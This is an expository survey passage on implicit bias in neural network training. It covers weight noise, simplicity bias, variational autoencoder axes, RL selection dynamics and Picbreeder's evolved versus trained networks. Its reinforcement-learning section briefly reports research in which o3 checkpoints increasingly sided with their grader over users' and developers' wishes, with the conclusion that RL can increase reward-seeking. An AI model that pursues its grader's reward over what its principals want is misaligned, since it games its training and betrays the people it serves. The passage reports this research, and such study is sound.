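A network that receives p and c and has to output 2c can do so in more than one way. A compact solution has one active hidden unit, which computes √2·c, and a readout weight of √2. A mixed solution has two hidden units that compute p + c and p, with readout weights of 2 and −2. The second unit cancels the position signal p in the first, so the output is 2c. The compact solution has the minimum weight norm.

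### Which kinds of robustness constrain the representation

Noise in the inputs affects both of these networks equally. It passes through the whole network, so its effect depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, which is the same in both. In general, Braun and colleagues prove that independent input noise with variance σ² adds

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖²

to the expected loss, where ‖·‖² is the size defined above. Robustness to input noise therefore selects the least-squares solutions, whose hidden representations can be almost anything.

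Low error on new data doesn't constrain the representation either, because that error also depends only on the network's overall input-output map. The new data may vary in input directions that stayed constant during training, and responding to them as well as possible may require a different map, but the hidden layer is still largely undetermined.

Noise in the weights is different, because it acts inside the network. An error in a readout weight matters more when the hidden activation it multiplies is large, and an error in an input weight matters more when the readout weight is large. If the noise in each layer has a suitable scale, the expected increase in loss for P training examples is

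(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant) / 2P,

where the columns of X are the training inputs. The first two terms are exactly what the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, so only these solutions are the most robust. In the colour example, suppose p and c are independent with variance 1, and every weight receives equally strong noise. When the noise is small, the mixed network's expected squared error is about three times that of the compact one. Its unnecessary position signals have to cancel exactly, and noise prevents this.

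Braun and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, whose solutions nobody has fully described. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. The similarities between its hidden activations reflected the digit classes. They then changed the network's weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

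In a stricter test, they altered eight such networks in ways that should exactly preserve each network's function on the kind of images it had seen. They rescaled units, duplicated them, added units with no effect on the output, or changed weights from input directions that never varied in the training images. Without noise, none of these changes raised the test error. Under input noise, only the last change did harm. Under weight noise, the first three made the networks more fragile, though duplicating units did less harm because the copies' errors partly averaged out. These results agree with the linear theory but cover only the alterations the researchers chose.

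Their analysis doesn't determine which class training will reach, but the conservation law gives one answer for linear networks. Under gradient flow, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant, so if the weights start near zero, the two layers stay balanced. If such a network reaches the minimum loss, it ends close to a minimum weight-norm solution. A very weak penalty on large weights, applied for long enough, also favours these solutions. Large learning rates can have a similar effect because they exclude sharp solutions, which are also sensitive to noise in the weights.

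This is encouraging for premise 3 only if the task depends on every latent variable, since a compact solution discards any variable the task doesn't need. Even then, two runs may match each other more closely than they match the latent variables. In the network that outputs 4p and c, the minimum weight-norm solution represents 2p and c, up to a rotation or reflection. Two runs would differ only by that rotation or reflection, but both would stretch position relative to colour, so they would match the latent variables only up to a linear transformation.

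The class of solution can also distort comparisons between networks. A linear map can compute the compact network's activations from the mixed network's, but not the other way round. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well a linear map could predict one network's activations from another's depended more on the networks' classes than on whether they computed the same function.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

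*Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) tests whether we can conclude that a task requires a mechanism when every training run finds it. The paper uses three small tasks from neuroscience and recurrent networks, which process a sequence by repeatedly updating their own activity. For each task, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks, with ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights.

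One task was to remember an angle through a delay and then report it. The standard networks stored the angle in a ring of stable activity patterns, with one point on the ring for each angle. In the other tasks, the networks had to add up one of two noisy signals, chosen by a cue, or remember the latest sign received on each of three channels. The standard networks again learned the usual mechanisms, with stable patterns arranged along two lines for the signal task and at the corners of a cube for the three-channel task.

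Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network and penalised it whenever its activity could linearly predict that of a standard network. They left the part of the activity that drives the output out of this comparison, because any two successful networks must share it. The new network's activity rotated during the delay, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it, so the network stored the angle without a ring of stable patterns. The penalty also produced oscillating solutions to the other two tasks. In the task with two signals, a linear probe accurately read the cue from standard networks, but reading it with similar accuracy from the first penalised network required a nonlinear probe.

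Standard networks usually performed better than the penalised ones under the training conditions, so the training loss itself may have favoured them slightly. Under harder conditions, the order sometimes reversed. With strong noise and a long delay, the first penalised network stored angles considerably better than the standard ones, but with a short delay it did considerably worse. A second penalised network did moderately better than the standard ones at adding up very noisy signals.

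These comparisons use only a couple of penalised networks per task, but that is enough to show that the agreement among the standard runs did not come from the task alone. This matters in practice to neuroscientists, who use such networks to suggest how the brain might work, because recordings of memory-related brain activity are often more changeable than the standard solution predicts.

### From small models to large ones

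Nobody can calculate a large network's training path as we can for two weights, but some regularities carry over. When Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to that value. Larger learning rates therefore led to flatter regions of the loss. Simon and colleagues also cite experiments in which smaller batches had a similar effect. They cite recent work, too, that closely predicts the path of several optimisers by adding a curvature penalty to gradient flow. The choice of optimiser and its settings can affect how well a network generalises and how far it can be compressed.

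This evidence is about the shape of the loss and the network's performance. It doesn't show that a flatter solution in a large language model represents the world more accurately.

The order of the training data can also matter. It doesn't affect the final answer in linear regression started from zero, because every update is a combination of the training inputs. Order does matter in the two-weight network trained with finite steps, because each step changes w₁² − w₂² by an amount that depends on the current error. Showing the network a large input before a small one leads to slightly different weights than showing them in reverse. How much order affects the representations of large language models is a separate empirical question.

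Continued training can even remove information. Papyan and colleagues observed that late in training, a classifier's final hidden layer maps all examples of a class to nearly the same point, and the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart. Later theorists explained this "neural collapse" as the lowest-loss arrangement when training includes a small penalty on large weights. A network trained to label squares as red, orange or blue would then place orange as far from red as from blue, and shades of red would become hard to tell apart. Once every label is right, preserving the similarity between red and orange or the differences between shades of red does not lower the loss.

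Language models usually go through further training after pretraining. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning is close to lazy, so it may mostly reuse features built during pretraining. If so, the solution selected in pretraining would limit which solutions fine-tuning can reach.

### Selection by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. This process can favour one solution over another even when both earn the same reward.

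Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A and B are correct and get a reward of 1, while C gets 0. Each answer has an adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes an answer's score at the rate π(R − R̄), where π is its probability, R its reward and R̄ the average reward. A's score therefore rises three times as fast as B's at first, because A starts out three times as likely. By the time C has fallen to 2%, A has risen to about 87% and B has fallen to 11%. With further training, A approaches 100%.

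The research group Geodesic calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result. As in the two-weight network, the starting point determines which solution training reaches when several satisfy the objective equally well.

Training can also favor one correct strategy over another because it works on more problems. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for this effect in language models trained on problems with checkable answers. According to the analysis, training can discourage a difficult method that suits one field and encourage a more widely usable one, such as brute calculation. A model trained this way might solve the same problems while representing less of their structure.

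Traits that earn no reward can still spread if they occur in answers that training makes more likely. If only answer A in the example contains a certain turn of phrase, the phrase rises from 60% of answers to 87%. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, gives the size of this change. If each answer either always or never has the trait, the change in the trait's frequency equals the covariance between having the trait and the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a simulated policy with a finite set of actions, in which a trait was correlated with the quality of the action. The equation closely tracked the trait's spread, and the researchers then tested it on small language models.

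In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They used it to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checked it against several reinforcement-learning set-ups. Such frameworks can explain why a behaviour spreads, but a behaviour can have more than one internal cause.

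Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, since both strategies earned the same reward.

A language model's grader usually rewards what its users want, so a model can do equally well in training by aiming to satisfy either one. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run and taught each version that its grader would reward something other than what its users or developers wanted. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training proceeds. The evidence comes from one family of models, and no theorem implies that other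 training runs must have the same effect.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to offer a possible explanation for why more varied training should favour reward-seeking. A habit that suits one environment is reinforced only by training in that environment, whereas reasoning about how to obtain reward can be reinforced in all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training environments are diverse enough.

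## Whether a preference for simple solutions can recover the latent variables

A reversible mixture of position and colour fits the data as well as position and colour themselves, but a learner that prefers simple solutions might still choose the true variables over the mixture. Zhang and colleagues give the most precise form of this argument. They prove that if a network performs a very large set of tasks in the simplest possible way, it must represent the true latent variables. The proof requires simple functions of those variables to appear among the tasks more often than they would if the tasks were drawn uniformly at random.

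### Counting the cost of a solution

Because computers store everything as bits, Zhang and colleagues restrict every latent variable to the values 1 and −1. In a simplified version of the drawing program, z₁ is 1 when the square is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and z₂ is 1 for blue and −1 for red. The product z₁z₂ is 1 for a blue square on the right or a red one on the left, and −1 for the other two pictures.

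Any function of such variables equals exactly one weighted sum of products of them. For example, the larger of z₁ and z₂ is

½ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½z₁z₂.

The function's degree is the number of variables in its longest product, which is 2 here. A network can compute an answer directly from the input, or compute a representation first and then the answer from that. The two routes may give identical outputs, so Zhang and colleagues compare them by adding up the degrees of the stages in each route. By their definition, a network has a "low-degree bias" if it reaches the solution with the lowest total.

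For a single task, the direct solution is never more complex than one that uses a full representation of the latent variables, because the representation includes things the task doesn't need. A representation reduces total complexity only when enough tasks share it. With d latent variables, the simplest representation has a complexity of at most d². For ten latent variables that is at most 100, so a representation that lowers the degree of every task by 2 reduces total complexity once there are more than 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues regard next-token prediction as a very large number of tasks learned together. Training a network to reconstruct its input, by contrast, does little to favor a representation, since copying is already simple.

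### Which representation is cheapest

Suppose there are three kinds of task: naming the square's side (z₁), naming its colour (z₂), and giving the product z₁z₂, which we call the pairing. Ignoring order and sign, two units can store both latent variables in only three ways. The table gives the total degree of the tasks for each way.

| Units | One task of each kind | 5 side, 4 colour, 1 pairing | 5 side, 1 colour, 4 pairing |
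|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| z₁ and z₁z₂ | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| z₂ and z₁z₂ | 4 | 15 | 15 |

A network that stores z₁ and z₁z₂ must multiply them to get the colour, z₂, because z₁ · z₁z₂ = z₂. Under each representation, one kind of task has complexity 2 and the other two have complexity 1. The totals leave out the complexity of computing the representation itself, which matters less as the number of tasks grows because the network only has to compute the representation once.

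With one task of each kind, all three representations have a complexity score of 4, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favor any of them. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, their "no free lunch" theorem. For tasks drawn uniformly from all possible functions of the latent variables, every representation that keeps all the information has the same average complexity score in the limit of many tasks. This is because changing the representation only reshuffles the complete list of tasks, so any tasks that become simpler are offset by others that become more complex.

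In the next column, the true latent variables have the lowest complexity, 11 against 14 and 15 for the alternatives. The recovery theorem generalises this case. To draw a task, we pick a maximum degree k at random, then choose uniformly among the functions of the latent variables with degree k or less. If every k has some chance of being picked, simple tasks are over-represented. As the number of tasks grows, the representation with the lowest complexity then recovers every latent variable up to order and sign, the strongest match in the first section's table.

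The condition includes k = 1, and the label for a non-constant task of degree 1 is always a latent variable or its negation, so some of the training labels give the latent variables directly. Such tasks may be very rare, but without them the result can fail. With three latent variables, the units z₁, z₁z₂ and z₁z₃ do as well as the true ones on any mixture of tasks with k = 2 and k = 3, because the product of any two of these units contains at most two latent variables. Zhang and colleagues expect such ties to be rare when there are more latent variables, but they have not proved it.

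The last column is a bigger problem for premise 3. It mirrors the column before it, and a network with the same bias would now store z₁ and z₁z₂. Recovery therefore depends on the tasks being simple in terms of the true latent variables. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that real data are highly compressible and that simple relationships between inputs and outputs are common. However, the tasks in the last column are just as simple overall, but in terms of different variables.

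A defender could reply that the true latent variables are just the ones that make the world's tasks simple. This fits the milder view of premise 1, but the defender then gives up the claim that they are the ones someone could change separately, unless there is a further argument that these are the same variables.

### From lowest degree to actual training

Zhang and colleagues assume that a network minimises total degree exactly, but do not derive this from gradient descent. They cite experiments in which many kinds of network favoured low-degree functions of Boolean inputs. Those experiments concern which input-output function a network learns, whereas the theorem requires a preference among networks that compute the same function through different representations.

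The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers somewhat closer evidence. It considers four objects built from two binary factors and every way of giving them two-bit codes. Of the 256 mappings, 24 give each object its own code. Eight of these are compositional, meaning that each bit follows one factor. They are z₁ and z₂ with every choice of order and sign, and the other 16 are the same variations of the two rival representations in the table. The thesis trains the same network from the same starting weights on each mapping and links shorter descriptions of the mapping to faster learning.

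*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) explains that compositional codes have short descriptions because they reuse rules. If objects have two attributes with three values each, a compositional code needs two rules with three entries each, while a typical code needs a separate entry for each of the nine objects. Only 72 of the 362,880 possible codes are compositional, so a preference for short descriptions could greatly reduce the number of candidates.

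However, the networks in the thesis received the code as their training target, so we can't infer from their learning speed which code a network would learn in its own hidden layer. The simplest mappings were also useless, because they gave every object the same code. A preference for simplicity would discard the latent variables altogether if the network didn't also need them to perform its tasks.

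The demands of the training tasks may be much of the reason networks recover latent variables. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) found that disentangled representations tended to appear when networks shared layers across many automatically generated tasks. Vafidis and Bhargava (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't need a preference for simplicity. They study agents that gather evidence over time and make several classifications of the same hidden state. If the estimated probabilities are accurate, each one acts as a coordinate of that state, and enough of them determine it. Recurrent networks trained on such tasks learned disentangled representations and could predict the latent factors outside the training distribution.

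Researchers can also build the preference into the method instead of relying on an unstated bias of the optimiser. *DSReg* (2026) assumes Gaussian latent variables, which an existing method recovers up to a linear map, and adds a penalty that favours sparse dependencies between variables. It proves that the penalty singles out each latent variable, provided that no two have the same pattern of effects. The result still depends on these assumptions about how the data were generated.

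### Fitting the architecture to the tasks

In the table, a product of two units is always more complex than a single unit, but an architecture might reverse this. Suppose multiplying two units has a complexity of 1, while passing on the second unit alone has a complexity of 2. For the mixture with five side tasks, four colour tasks and one pairing task, the total complexity is now at least 14 with the true latent variables and 11 with z₁ and z₁z₂ stored instead. Changing the architecture can therefore change which representation is simplest, even when the world and the tasks stay the same.

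A network builds its solutions from a set of basic functions. Zhang and colleagues call a change to these functions "compatible" if it leaves the degree of every product unchanged, and their recovery theorem still holds after such a change. After some incompatible changes, the simplest representation mixes the latent variables so thoroughly that recovering one of them requires a function of high degree.

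Experiments with continuous data illustrate this. A ReLU network's output is made up of straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line once the input is far enough from the training data. A network that has fitted y = x² between −1 and 1 might continue from (1, 1) with a slope of 2 and predict 3 at x = 2, where the correct value is 4. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the ReLUs in each layer with units that either squared their input or passed it on unchanged. They trained the original and modified networks on polynomials between −1 and 1 and tested them between −2 and 2. The modified networks were much more accurate on polynomials of degree 2 and 3.

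The same change helped transformers predict the motion of simulated balls. One setting had a single ball falling under gravity, and the other had two balls colliding. The models trained on a million sequences, then had to continue new sequences from their first three frames. The balls in the new sequences were larger and faster than any in training. Both the standard and the modified transformer had almost no training error, but the modified one made smaller errors on the new sequences in both settings.

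These results show that architecture influences which of many well-fitting functions a network learns. They are weaker evidence about latent variables, because Zhang and colleagues measured predictions and did not look for quantities such as velocity inside the networks. Squaring units also suit polynomials and falling bodies particularly well. Zhang and colleagues answer that a designer need not know the right function in advance. They argue that their networks could have relied on the remaining ReLUs, so a designer could include several kinds of unit and let training determine which ones the network uses.

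### Gradient descent and concept directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives part of its result from gradient descent. In its model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next token, and the context settles some concepts while leaving others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word concerns royalty but leaves gender open, so the word could be "king" or "queen". Gender has a linear representation if the difference between the output vectors of "king" and "queen" points in the same direction as the difference between those of "man" and "woman".

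Accurate prediction alone can produce this. Suppose the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, as they would be if the concepts were independent. Then, by the log-ratio formula behind Roeder and colleagues' theorem, both differences have the same inner product with the representation of every such context. The two vectors can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these representations.

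Gradient descent aligns the remaining directions through contexts that do determine gender. After a context that requires a female word, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax can only approach zero, so the relevant scores keep growing and the vectors that produce them converge only in direction, as in maximum-margin classification. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem by holding the context vectors fixed. Gradient descent then minimises the same loss for each difference between a male word and its female counterpart, so all the differences approach the same direction.

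Suppose, for example, that the vector for male contexts is (1, 0) and the vector for female contexts is (0, −1). For a difference vector (a, b), the loss is

exp(−a) + exp(−b).

If "king" minus "queen" starts at (3, 0) and "man" minus "woman" starts at (0, 2), the two differences are perpendicular at first. After 1,000 units of time under gradient flow, they are at about (6.93, 6.91) and (6.91, 6.92), almost parallel. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the context vectors are trained too, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the context vectors lines up with the same direction.

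In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, difference vectors for the same concept were only partly aligned, and those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. The direction from French to Spanish sentences also matched the corresponding direction between tokens better than it matched the directions for unrelated concepts.

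The proof covers a simplified part of next-token prediction, in a model where every combination of concepts has its own token. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses the objective more fully for fixed context vectors. In this setting, gradient descent makes the difference in score between any two tokens that can follow a context match their log-odds.

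Neither analysis explains why the concepts should be the right ones. In Jiang and colleagues' model, if the training contexts determine only the first concept, the output vectors cluster by that concept alone. The data must therefore determine which concepts are represented, much as the tasks do in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, and gradient descent then gives those concepts consistent directions. Jiang and colleagues doubt that recovering the whole true model is always necessary, and suggest that for some purposes the representation may only need to preserve particular structure.

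### An accidental bias in variational autoencoders

Some of the variational autoencoders that Locatello and colleagues tested separated the latent variables quite well, even though rotating the code seemed to make no difference to the objective. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the random noise that the encoder adds to its code before the decoder reconstructs the image. The noise in different coordinates could be correlated, but standard implementations make it independent for computational convenience, and as a result rotating the code can change the objective.

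Their example is a decoder that turns a code (x, y) into the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the noise in x has variance σₓ² and the noise in y has variance σᵧ², the expected squared error that it causes is

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ².

The penalty on the code in effect fixes the product σₓσᵧ, which we can set to 1. The expected error is smallest, at 24.5, when x gets much less noise than y, because x affects the outputs more. We can also rotate the code by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation. Without noise this would change nothing, but with noise the expected error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², which is at least 52.4. Both coordinates of the rotated code affect the outputs substantially, so putting most of the noise on either one causes a large error.

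The lowest error that any rotation allows is about 23.2, reached about 5 degrees from the original axes, where changes in the two coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the noise pushes nonlinear decoders towards the same property around each data point. Principal component analysis (PCA) similarly describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which they vary most. The property is also close to the condition Gresele and colleagues proposed for real generators, so the standard implementation happens to favour generators of that kind.

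A control experiment by Rolínek and colleagues supports the explanation. The β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight on the penalty, scored an average of 0.33 out of 1 for disentanglement on dSprites. When they allowed correlated noise, the score fell to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, work out when the noise determines the latent axes. With Gaussian noise, a rotation can leave the objective unchanged if the coordinates have equal noise variances. If position and colour affected the pixels equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, the noise would not favour encoding them in separate coordinates over mixing them. Kumar and Poole add that the optimum could be unique despite the large differences Locatello and colleagues found between random seeds, since some runs may have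 stopped short of it. The preference for particular axes comes from the form of the loss, and they checked in a small experiment that the optimiser was not responsible.

The bias recovers the latent variables only if they happen to line up with these PCA-like directions. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, suspected that the latent variables of the standard test images did line up this way. They trained a network to make small changes to every image that kept the latent variables the same but made a mixed code from an earlier run easier to decode and a well-separated code harder to decode. For comparison, they also added random noise of the same maximum size to the original images.

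The scores below are averages over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure how much more information one coordinate contains about each latent variable than any other coordinate does.

| Method | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, random noise | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
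| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On Shapes3D, the targeted changes nearly eliminated the β-VAE's success, while random noise did not reduce it. The evidence from dSprites is less clear, because noise alone also lowered the score. SlowVAE's scores fell too, even though it uses sequences of images and has its own identifiability theorem. In practice, it must have relied partly on the same alignment. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which also uses sequences but is not a variational autoencoder, was unaffected. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world data have the alignment that the benchmarks had.

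### Whether simplicity depends on the architecture

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, separated the effect of architecture from that of gradient descent by studying networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting function by how rapidly it oscillated, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it could be compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

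Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With sine or tanh activations, greater depth and larger weights made the functions much more complex. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales activations, made simple functions more likely, while multiplying activations together, as attention does, made complex ones more likely. These differences tended to persist after training by gradient descent.

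Neural networks therefore don't all have a bias towards simplicity, and the bias isn't always useful. Teney and colleagues found that architectures with a bias towards complexity could do better on tasks such as modular arithmetic. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports a search for new activation functions, some of which improved generalisation, in a study of tabular data, regression, algorithmic tasks and cases where networks learn misleading shortcuts. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simplicity or complexity, whose random functions contained all frequencies equally. The functions looked like white noise, and the architecture was practically useless.

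Simplicity depends on how we write down the latent variables, even before we choose an architecture. A computer can number four positions from left to right as 00, 01, 10 and 11, or use the Gray code, 00, 01, 11 and 10. In the notation with 1 and −1, the second Gray bit is the product of the two ordinary bits, so the ordinary code corresponds to the pair z₁, z₂ and the Gray code to the pair z₁, z₁z₂. Zhang and colleagues' theorem would return whichever code made the tasks simpler.

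Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, comes closest to a universal standard of simplicity. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, however large the object. By the same reasoning, if a short program translates between two sets of latent variables, the shortest descriptions in terms of each set differ only slightly in length. For example, a single multiplication turns z₁z₂ back into z₂. Kolmogorov complexity can therefore rule out very contrived alternatives, but it barely distinguishes position and colour from their sum and difference. It is also impossible to compute in general, which is why Zhang and colleagues used degree instead.

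The amount of data also affects which rule a preference for simplicity favors. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of a rule and of the data given that rule. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and leaves half a bit of uncertainty per example, while a more accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. The shortcut gives the shorter total up to 2,250 examples, after which the accurate rule does. In a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved between features in the order the theory predicted. More data can also do harm by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

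The content of the data can have a similar effect. Linguists distinguish rules based on word order from rules based on a sentence's hierarchical structure. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) argues that the training data determine which kind of rule a language model's preference for simplicity favours.

Researchers have tried many architectures and kept the ones that generalise well, so the simplicity bias of today's networks probably suits many real tasks. But they chose those architectures mainly for their performance, which depends on the input-output function. A network can be accurate because its bias over functions suits the task and still store z₁ and z₁z₂.

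## Where trained networks depart from the underlying structure

Premise 3 fails if training produces a network that fits the data without representing their structure, even though a better organised network with the same outputs was available. A direct test needs both networks, and researchers rarely have the better organised one. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found some of these better organised networks on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures.

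### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each Picbreeder picture comes from its own small network. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs its hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. The evolutionary algorithm NEAT then randomly changed the parents' weights and sometimes added neurons or connections. Over many generations, abstract blobs turned into skulls, butterflies and apples.

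These networks are unusually easy to inspect. A hidden neuron has one activation for each pixel, so we can view the neuron as an image by colouring each pixel according to its activation. If the activation depends on how far a pixel is from the vertical midline but not on which side it lies, the left and right halves of the image mirror each other.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, using all 65,536 pixels at each of 100,000 steps. The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained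 network, the two sides don't match until the output layer, and the earlier layers contain irregular patterns. The butterfly and the apple gave similar results, as did ordinary ReLU networks.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation "fractured" if separate parts of the network do the same job in different cases, as when one mechanism produces the left cheek and another the right. It is "entangled" if things that should vary independently affect one another, for example if changing the mouth also distorts the eyes. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults. Their ideal, a unified factored representation, computes each regularity once and keeps independent parts separate.

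Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, a procedure called a weight sweep. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly smear or break up the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, but published the complete set.

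A trained network's individual neurons could look disordered even if the network were well organised along rotated axes. To test for this, Kumar and colleagues viewed each layer along its principal components, and also changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved network's skull image changed in meaningful ways even along random directions.

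### How much one picture can show

The evolved network generated the training data, so the architecture can represent the generator exactly, but training did not recover it. However, a single picture contains only some of the structure that people see in it. The symmetry is present in the pixels, so a learner could have used it, but the width of the mouth never varies, so nothing in the data marks it as a separate variable. The trained network's inability to open the skull's mouth therefore bears more on premise 2 than on premise 3, and the missing symmetry is the stronger evidence. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might learn to represent symmetry once for all of them, but they doubt that this would help with topics on which there is little data.

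The two networks also had different histories. The skull's ancestors became symmetric after 20 to 36 steps, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later networks inherited the symmetry. People guided every step, so the evolved network benefited from human judgements that were not available to gradient descent. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and no human choices. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the fixed objective may matter more than the use of gradient descent. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human users, but the project didn't aim to reproduce the quality of the original representations.

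Huizinga and colleagues had earlier surveyed Picbreeder networks and found well-separated controls in many of them, which makes it less likely that the three pictures were lucky finds among thousands.

### Helping gradient descent find the structure

Gradient descent can find solutions closer to the evolved ones when the network is constrained. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same pictures and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in their layer. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and many of its remaining neurons were symmetric. Three standard pruning methods kept the same number of weights but did not produce comparable structure.

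Do and colleagues scored the results by changing each remaining weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The standard methods scored 0 on all three pictures. The new method always scored above 0, and better optimisers raised its score. The measure is rather generous, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

The scores peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell when the researchers added or removed layers. The structure broke down when a single network had to draw all three pictures, so more varied data may not unify a representation. Do and colleagues also argue that the share of good solutions that are well structured shrinks toward zero as width grows. That alone doesn't show that training rarely finds well-structured networks, because training doesn't pick solutions at random, as the previous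 two sections described.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture but changed the loss. While the main network trains, a second network is trained to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. The main network's loss includes a penalty for activations that the second network reconstructs badly, which should favour regular patterns. With this penalty, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with more symmetric neurons, though not from every random seed. These networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

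Sheppard and colleagues then trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97. Networks often fit the training problems early but solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay alone, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, the median run reached 99% accuracy on new problems after 98,000 steps. Adding the most effective form of the penalty reduced the median to 8,000 steps. Gradient descent can evidently reach more regular solutions sooner, but here the preference for them came from an explicit term in the loss, so the result offers little support for relying on implicit bias.

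### Whether the disorder matters

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, looked for a practical difference in how networks that produce the same output, such as the skull, in different ways respond to further training. Training a network on new data often damages what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), they began with the function |x|, which a network can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). They built such a network by hand and trained others to match it.

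They then fine-tuned each network on positive values of x only, moving the slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and back. After 20 rounds, they measured the error on negative values. It had risen slightly for the hand-built network and much more for the trained ones. In a similar test with 30 rounds of training on part of a picture, the rest of the evolved skull's face stayed intact, while the trained skull gradually degraded.

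The advantage disappeared when the new task's target was a sawtooth wave or an X painted over one side of the skull. The hand-built network also forgot more when the slope changed in one large jump.

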